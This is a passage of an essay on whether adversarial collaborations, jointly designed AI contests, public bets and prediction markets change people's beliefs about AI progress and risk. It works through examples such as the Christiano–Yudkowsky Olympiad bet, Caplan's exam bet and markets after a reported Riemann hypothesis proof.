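Joint design can also weaken the test itself. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from a different collaboration on consciousness called INTREPID, explains that every theory needs a prediction for every experiment. If a theory has little bearing on an experiment, its supporters have to add assumptions to produce a prediction, and they then have low confidence in it. The rivals may also settle on an experiment about a side issue because all their theories make predictions about it. The failure of such predictions is only a small setback for the theories' supporters.

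### Is it enough to find the disagreement?

Defenders of the method reply that it can succeed without changing anyone's mind, by showing exactly where the two sides disagree. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the researchers who had taken part in such projects reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group said they had learned when their own intuition holds and when their opponent's does.

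A joint study can also leave both sides with less to argue about. Bowes and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity*, tested whether conservatives, political extremists or neither are worse at changing their beliefs to fit evidence. In two studies with 6,181 people, they found differences too small to support strong claims about any group.

The AI-risk project did identify some sources of the disagreement. Both groups thought powerful AI was very likely this century. Their estimates were also fairly close for a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or a collapse in well-being, to which the concerned gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. They differed about speed, with the median concerned participant expecting AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045 and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics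 relied on how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned thought a theoretical case could outweigh such precedents.

Locating the disagreement is useful, but any project that changed no minds can easily claim to have done so. One way to test the claim is to ask whether the participants can now settle the narrower question. The two theories of consciousness pass this test because their supporters can look for the missing synchrony with better recordings. The AI-risk project mostly fails it, because the differences it found concern events after 2030 and general attitudes to evidence. No single question that its participants could settle by 2030 explains more than about a tenth of the gap.

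There may also be an easier way to find out where the two sides disagree. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed arguments about AI that optimists and pessimists had made on Lex Fridman's podcast. Like the institute's project, it traced disagreements about risk more to different forecasts and causal models than to different values. The researchers say that this gives bystanders much of the same information. However, podcast guests don't give conditional forecasts, so the analysis can't show how little an answer to the METR question would narrow the disagreement.

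Most of the 2023 questions will be resolved in 2030. If the institute then surveys the same 22 people again, it can check whether those who said they would change their estimates actually did.

### A contest designed by both sides

Arbitrating these projects takes labour, and software may help. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI in a dispute between psychologists about whether members of a minority stand out so much that people notice them more (*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). We can't tell from one dispute how much AI adds, because nobody can run it again without AI. In an argument about what AI can do, opponents would also have a good reason to reject an AI system as the arbiter, although they might accept one that searched for experiments on which their predictions differ.

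No company and critic have yet jointly designed a major public contest in the way Kahneman proposed. The closest example in this history is the 2017 Libratus match, for which the professionals agreed on the number of hands beforehand. The match settled who was better at poker, but nobody had to say what a win would imply about anything else.

The most important decision is which contest to hold, and the reasoning behind the crux ranking can help. Suppose Ruth gives a 20% chance to the claim that within five years one AI system will be able to do any job people do at a computer, and Omar gives it 70%. They could hold a mathematics olympiad, which they agree AI would win 99% of the time if the claim is true and 95% if it is false. Or they could hold a month-long project in a field new to both the AI and its human rivals, for which they agree the figures are 80% and 20%.

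| | Ruth afterwards | Omar afterwards | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins the olympiad | 21% | 71% | 50 |
| AI loses the olympiad | 5% | 32% | 27 |
| AI wins the project contest | 50% | 90% | 40 |
| AI loses the project contest | 6% | 37% | 31 |

Ruth and Omar both think AI will almost certainly win the olympiad, so they should expect to be as far apart afterwards as they are now. The project contest brings them closer whoever wins. It is also riskier for a company, which may be why companies prefer olympiads. If they can't agree on the 80% and 20%, they have found their disagreement before anyone has paid for a contest.

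They would then need an arbiter whom neither side employs and written rules for the points disputed in earlier contests: the software around the model, the computing budget, human help, close scores and technical faults. They should also agree on the human opponents. Martínez showed how much the choice of comparison group mattered for GPT-4's bar exam result, and both sides can argue about that choice more honestly before they know the score.

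Kahneman's requirement that both sides publish together matters more for AI demonstrations than in psychology, because a company usually chooses which of its results the public sees. The contract should require the company to disclose earlier attempts and to publish the result if it loses. If the company wins, the critic would have to sign the same article. Both should state their new probabilities immediately after the result and again some months later, to show whether any change of mind lasts.

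## Do prediction markets and bets move beliefs?

Two people who can't agree on a contest can still bet on events they aren't involved in. They have to choose a deadline, a test and odds, and the loser has to pay. In a *prediction market*, many people bet on the same question by buying and selling shares in an outcome, and anyone can see the price.

### From a price to a probability

Suppose a share pays $1 if an AI system wins a certain contest next year and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who thinks a win has a 30% chance values the share at 30 cents, so she expects to profit by buying at 20 cents or selling at 40. Purchases push the price up and sales push it down until the two balance. The price in cents is then roughly the percentage chance that the traders as a group give a win, though traders with more money have more influence on it, and small errors may not be worth anyone's time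 to correct.

The main sites differ in what people risk. Kalshi uses real money, and *Bettor Up* (Lane, 2026) describes how the site expanded after a court victory in 2024 and announced markets on medical trials in July 2026. Manifold uses play money. Metaculus members submit probabilities, and the site combines them and scores each person's accuracy, so it isn't strictly a market.

The odds of a private bet also imply a probability. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person. MacAskill's side wins if American output per person, adjusted for inflation, grows at least 15% in one year by the end of 2033. They risk $1 to win $4, so they break even on average if their chance of winning is 20%.

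The *resolution criteria* are the written rules for settling a bet or forecasting question. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) measures growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession would not count. Good criteria are hard to find for a vague event. Two people who bet on whether the AI market would crash chose revenue thresholds for three prominent companies. They acknowledged in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* that many possible criteria could be met for reasons unrelated to a crash.

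Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly started the Long Bets Foundation in 2002 partly because forecasters face so few consequences for being wrong. Wired explained at the time that people forget most failed predictions and remember the few successes when somebody wants the credit. A public bet keeps the failures on record. Since many bets on AI involve only a few hundred dollars, the risk of embarrassment probably does more than the money to make bettors careful.

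### Pricing a demonstration before it happens

Before a public contest that a machine could win or lose, prediction markets could show how much the result should count as evidence. Organisers would open two markets on the same broad claim, for example that within five years one AI system will be able to do any job people do at a computer. The first market would refund all trades unless the machine wins, and the second would refund them unless it loses. The first price is traders' estimate of the claim's probability if the machine wins, and the second is their estimate if it loses. The difference between the prices shows how much traders think the result should affect belief in the claim.

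For the observer who gave the machine a 66% chance of winning, the prices would be about 27 cents and 6 cents, a difference of 21. The price of the claim should be 20 cents, the weighted average of the two. If it were 30, at least one price would be wrong and a trader could profit from the mismatch.

The difference can be misleading on its own. Ruth, who thought AI would almost certainly win a mathematics olympiad, would be at 21% after a win and 5% after a loss. Those estimates are 16 points apart, but the win she expects would raise her estimate by only one point. The price given a loss would also be unreliable, because traders in that market would nearly always get their money back and would have little reason to study the question.

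The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano came close to publishing such a pair of prices for himself. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), he gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Eliezer Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano wrote that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, but that a silver or bronze would not change it. If he gave gold an 8% chance, conservation of expected evidence puts his probability after no gold at (25 − 0.08 × 40) / 0.92, or 23.7%. The probabilities after gold and after no gold differ by about 16 points, and about 15 of those come from the increase after a gold, which he thought unlikely.

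### What the bets did to the bettors

Christiano and Yudkowsky staked reputation instead of money. Christiano gave an AI an 8% chance of winning gold and Yudkowsky gave it 16%, so Christiano offered him one bit of "epistemic credit", meaning a doubling, if it happened. Without a gold, Christiano would have earned a factor of 92/84, or about an eighth of a bit. He first suggested that, after a gold, observers who had trusted the two equally should give Yudkowsky's opinion twice the weight. A commenter called this far too strong, and Christiano largely agreed, since neither man had studied the question for long.

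In 2025, before the contest, Christiano commented on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a Manifold market about the forecast, to explain how he would judge the result. He would count only fully correct solutions, allow four and a half hours for each day's problems, and accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible. A company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best. He also had to clear up a disagreement about the deadline. Yudkowsky had spoken of the end of 2025, while Christiano had meant the 2025 Olympiad itself. After the gold-medal announcements in July, Christiano confirmed that the market should pay out.

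By then he had already conceded, in the same comment, that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected, and that he had overestimated how hard the tasks were, as people tend to in fields they know. But confirming a gold medal did not require him to publish a new figure for 2040. One reader said that by the end they had lost track of what the original disagreement was about.

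The gold medal may also have been weaker evidence than Christiano assumed in 2022. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any AI had solved. Christiano had foreseen this possibility and had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for that, so the models' failure on it didn't count in Christiano's favor.

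Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, changed his mind about AI's ability to do well on exams long before his bet on it was due. ChatGPT had got a D on his labour economics midterm, and he thought enthusiasm about AI looked like "mass hysteria", since he estimated that at least 95% of new technologies that promise a great deal disappoint. Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at the research group Epoch AI, wanted to test Caplan's beliefs, as he explains in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. Barnett paid $500 in January 2023. Under the terms in *AI Bet!*, an AI of Barnett's choice would get one attempt at each of Caplan's six most recent midterms by the end of January 2029, and Caplan would pay Barnett $500 if it got an A on at least five. Caplan would mark the exams, and Barnett could appeal to another economist.

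Two months later GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the midterm that ChatGPT had nearly failed, an A and the fourth-highest mark. Caplan writes in Bet On It's *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he first suspected his blog post had leaked into the training data, though knowledgeable friends told him it had not. He then tried an exam from an entirely new course, and GPT-4 got the top mark. "This is the real deal," he wrote in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. After checking the most obvious way the result could be wrong, he gave up his view of what the system could do, with almost six years left on the bet. A program can get top marks in economics and still do little for the economy, so this does not settle whether AI will disappoint as a technology.

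Barnett had been on the other side of a similar bet. In 2022, according to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he and Tamay Besiroglu offered even odds that no more than one of several milestones would happen by January 2026. The milestones included a score above 80% on every task in a large general-knowledge exam and a training run costing about $1 billion. When they looked likely to lose, one of the pair wrote that his "AI timelines were simply too long" and that he had not thought carefully about the milestones, since past trends already implied a loss.

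In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that by June 2025 AI would be able to draw complicated scenes correctly. According to Surge AI, a data-labelling company that judged the images, a model had to get at least three of five descriptions right, with ten tries at each. One description had a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in its mouth. Vitor was defending a claim about what the task requires. He had written that truly solving the problem seemed to him "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general AI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*.

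The title of that post was premature. Independent raters rejected the images Alexander offered in September 2022, and later models also failed, one partly because its red basketballs looked orange. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) reports a clear success by ChatGPT. Vitor said afterwards that judging only the best of ten images had made the task too easy. He had noticed this soon after making the bet but had not tried to withdraw.

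*Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, by Marcus, granted that Alexander had won on the specifics but denied that AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to build and understand a whole from its parts. The two then argued on Astral Codex Ten about what Marcus had originally claimed. Marcus said his main claim in 2022 was that training on more data would not by itself fix invented facts and bad reasoning. A reader replied with examples Marcus had once used to show that language models did not understand, and newer models handled all of them well. Both could be right, since newer models can handle every old example without settling the general claim. That is a good reason to state the general claim alongside the examples when first publishing them.

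*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage in December 2024, lists ten tasks and says that an AI able to do eight of them would be strong evidence of general AI. Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, will donate $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if AI falls short, and Marcus will donate $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if it doesn't. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. They warned readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, and each promised to donate his stake whoever wins, so the bet only decides who picks the charities.

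Three of the ten tasks in the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage are to write a Pulitzer-calibre book, write an Oscar-calibre screenplay and make a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery, each with little or no human involvement. An AI that did all the others would complete only seven. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. The judges may have to decide whether something like the Riemann proof counts as a Nobel-calibre discovery, and then how much Alpöge contributed will matter a great deal.

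The oldest of these bets is still open. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, with $20,000 going to the winner's chosen charity. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) gives both sides' arguments. GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in 2025, but the conversations lasted five minutes. Under the bet's rules, set out in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), each of three judges interviews one computer and three people for two hours each. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank for humanness must match or beat that of at least two of the three people. Even a machine indistinguishable from a person would sometimes fail the ranking test by chance.

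Strict terms can keep a bettor from claiming a win too readily. When the University of Reading announced in 2014 that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, Kurzweil could have claimed victory in his bet fifteen years early. Instead, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the chatbot lacking and predicted a long period of dubious claims.

The people who changed their minds most had bet on how fast AI would improve. Vitor and Marcus were defending ideas about what a task requires, and they could more easily say that the test was poor. Half a dozen bets are too few to establish a rule, and people willing to bet in public may be unusually willing to admit mistakes.

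### Before and after the Riemann proof

Just before Alpöge's announcement, the Metaculus forecast for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was about 2035. In July it had still been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters don't keep their entries up to date, so their true expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

A median date nine years away still leaves some chance of a proof in 2026. If the chance had been the same every year, it would have been about 7.4% a year, or one in 13, and about 0.8% in any 40 days. Shortly before the news, Claude was asked about a 40-day window and answered 0.05%, calling anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Claude later concluded that its biggest mistake was not treating the question as a clue, since someone who asks about so short a period may have heard something.

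Attention then turned to P versus NP, which asks, roughly, whether a computer can quickly solve every puzzle whose answers it can quickly check. Within a week, the price on Kalshi of somebody settling it before 2028 rose from about 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, although he thought 5% had been too low. The Riemann proof would need a likelihood ratio of 19 to justify a move from 5% to 50%, but only about 6 if the price should have started at 15%.

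The other prices made less sense. Traders gave a 16% chance of a solution before 2027, which was 37 days away. Mowshowitz thought that was too high and the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 too low. Patrick McKenzie, who had drawn attention to the market, didn't trade, partly because he doubted that his "whisper network" was better than other buyers'. His remark suggests that some traders were probably estimating how hard the mathematics was, while others were guessing what AI companies had already done in private. EconoTimes' *K33* (2026) noted that the problem was still unresolved on 27 November.

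By contrast, shares linked to Anthropic hardly moved, and Mowshowitz titled the last section of his post "The Market Does Not Care". Share prices reflect expected profits, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis earns at most a million-dollar prize. Investors may also have already expected Anthropic's systems to be about this good. Either way, the share price is weak evidence about the danger that worries Yudkowsky, because nobody can profit from pricing in a catastrophe that would make their shares worthless to them.

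### Did the slow forecasters catch up?

A forecaster who is repeatedly surprised in the same direction should suspect her method rather than bad luck. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised in six months tended to take between six and 18.

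Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, made formal forecasts in August 2025 as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel:

| Measure | Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 | Other forecasters | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% | Mostly lower | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% | Well below 23% on average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
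| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 6 hours | Mostly 3 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the leading AI companies | $225 billion | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $100 billion for those two by July 2026 |

His revenue forecast may turn out too high. He also correctly expected no large effects on output or employment yet, so the forecasters were not too slow on every question.

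Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and since he couldn't tell whether that would last, he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a reasonable hedge in early 2025, but it would have become a mistake if he had continued after another year on the faster trend. He also failed to see that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, because each doubles the score. Todd says he had corrected both problems by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards, but this is his own assessment of less than a year's forecasts.

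Most of Todd's misses have a single cause, so they are closer to one large error than to several independent ones. His forecast for mathematics was a separate error. In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent thought AI would not solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty until about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by December 2027, and OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026. Metaculus forecasters did react to that autumn's results. Between July and November, they moved their date for the Riemann hypothesis at least five years earlier, but it was still nine years away.

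Other scorecards are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath, against a result of 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on a test of research engineering and fairly close on two others, but 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. They have overestimated progress too. Metaculus opened *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* in December 2022. Forecasters reached 90% on yes, but the answer was no.

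The result also depends on whose forecasts one collects. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions, such as that AI would make radiologists obsolete or be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Only one of the five it had settled by September had come true. Predicting something for 2025 that arrives in 2026 counts as a miss on that scorecard but does quite well on Todd's. Both camps tend to be overconfident. When the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked his readers for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answer, the ranges on one question were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right.

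### When the price is a poor guide

In a thin market, one person can set the price. Soon after Manifold opened its Olympiad market in 2022, a trader reported betting the price down from 58% to 40%. Even 40% was closer to the outcome than Christiano's 8% or Yudkowsky's 16%, perhaps because the crowd knew something or because hardly anyone had traded yet. In 2025, before the contest, the price was 45%, and *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* notes that market prices had implied a gold that year was unlikely.

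Forecasters on different sites can also disagree about the same bet, so a reader who checks only one site learns only its users' view. The Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) covers the Kapor–Kurzweil bet, and in October 2025 its 525 forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. Three months earlier, the Manifold market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave him a 60% chance.

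Traders have less incentive to correct a price when a bet takes years to pay out. Suppose a claim about 2035 sells at 20 cents and a trader is certain that it is false. She can buy the opposite share for 80 cents and collect $1 in nine years, a return of about 2.5% a year. If her savings earn 4%, she does better to keep her money there unless the claim costs more than about 30 cents or the site pays interest on her stake. Prices of unlikely, distant events can therefore stay too high for years. The trader whose bets lowered the price in the Olympiad market complained about this, and Manifold's staff suggested ideas such as loans against long-term bets.

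The most serious limit is that broad claims such as "machines can think" have no settlement date and no judge whom both sides would accept. Traders can bet on growth, exams or Marcus's ten tasks instead, but a critic who loses such a bet can say, as Marcus said to Alexander, that it was not a bet on the original claim. Manifold's users even made markets on whether Marcus would change his mind. One page, *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, lists a 19% chance that he will say before 2030 that general AI has been achieved, a question that is easy to settle but is about Marcus rather than AI.

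### People who only look at the price

Bets and markets could have their largest effect on the many people who see the result but never trade. Michael Vassar, who took the other side of the bet described in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, asked his opponent how to turn winning such bets "into people actually updating". For AI, the best available evidence is how people say they would react. The sceptics in the 2023 project on AI risk said that a large rise in superforecasters' estimates would raise their own, but the project's results suggest that people are bad at predicting what will change their minds.

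No researchers seem to have shown people a market price on an AI question and measured their beliefs before and after. An experiment on elections suggests that a price would affect beliefs, though not always in the right way. Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes reported in 2020 that Americans who saw a candidate's probability of winning were more confident about who would win than those who saw the same forecast as a share of the vote. Many seemed to confuse the two numbers, taking an 80% chance of winning to mean a landslide.

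The P versus NP market can be misread in a different way. Its criteria don't mention AI, so a human solution would count too. Someone who glanced at it in late November, when the price was about 50%, might have concluded that AI had an even chance of settling another famous problem within about a year, and raised her view of general AI accordingly. To interpret the price, she would also have needed to know that it had been 5% a week earlier, and that one of the few people to comment on the change thought traders had overreacted.
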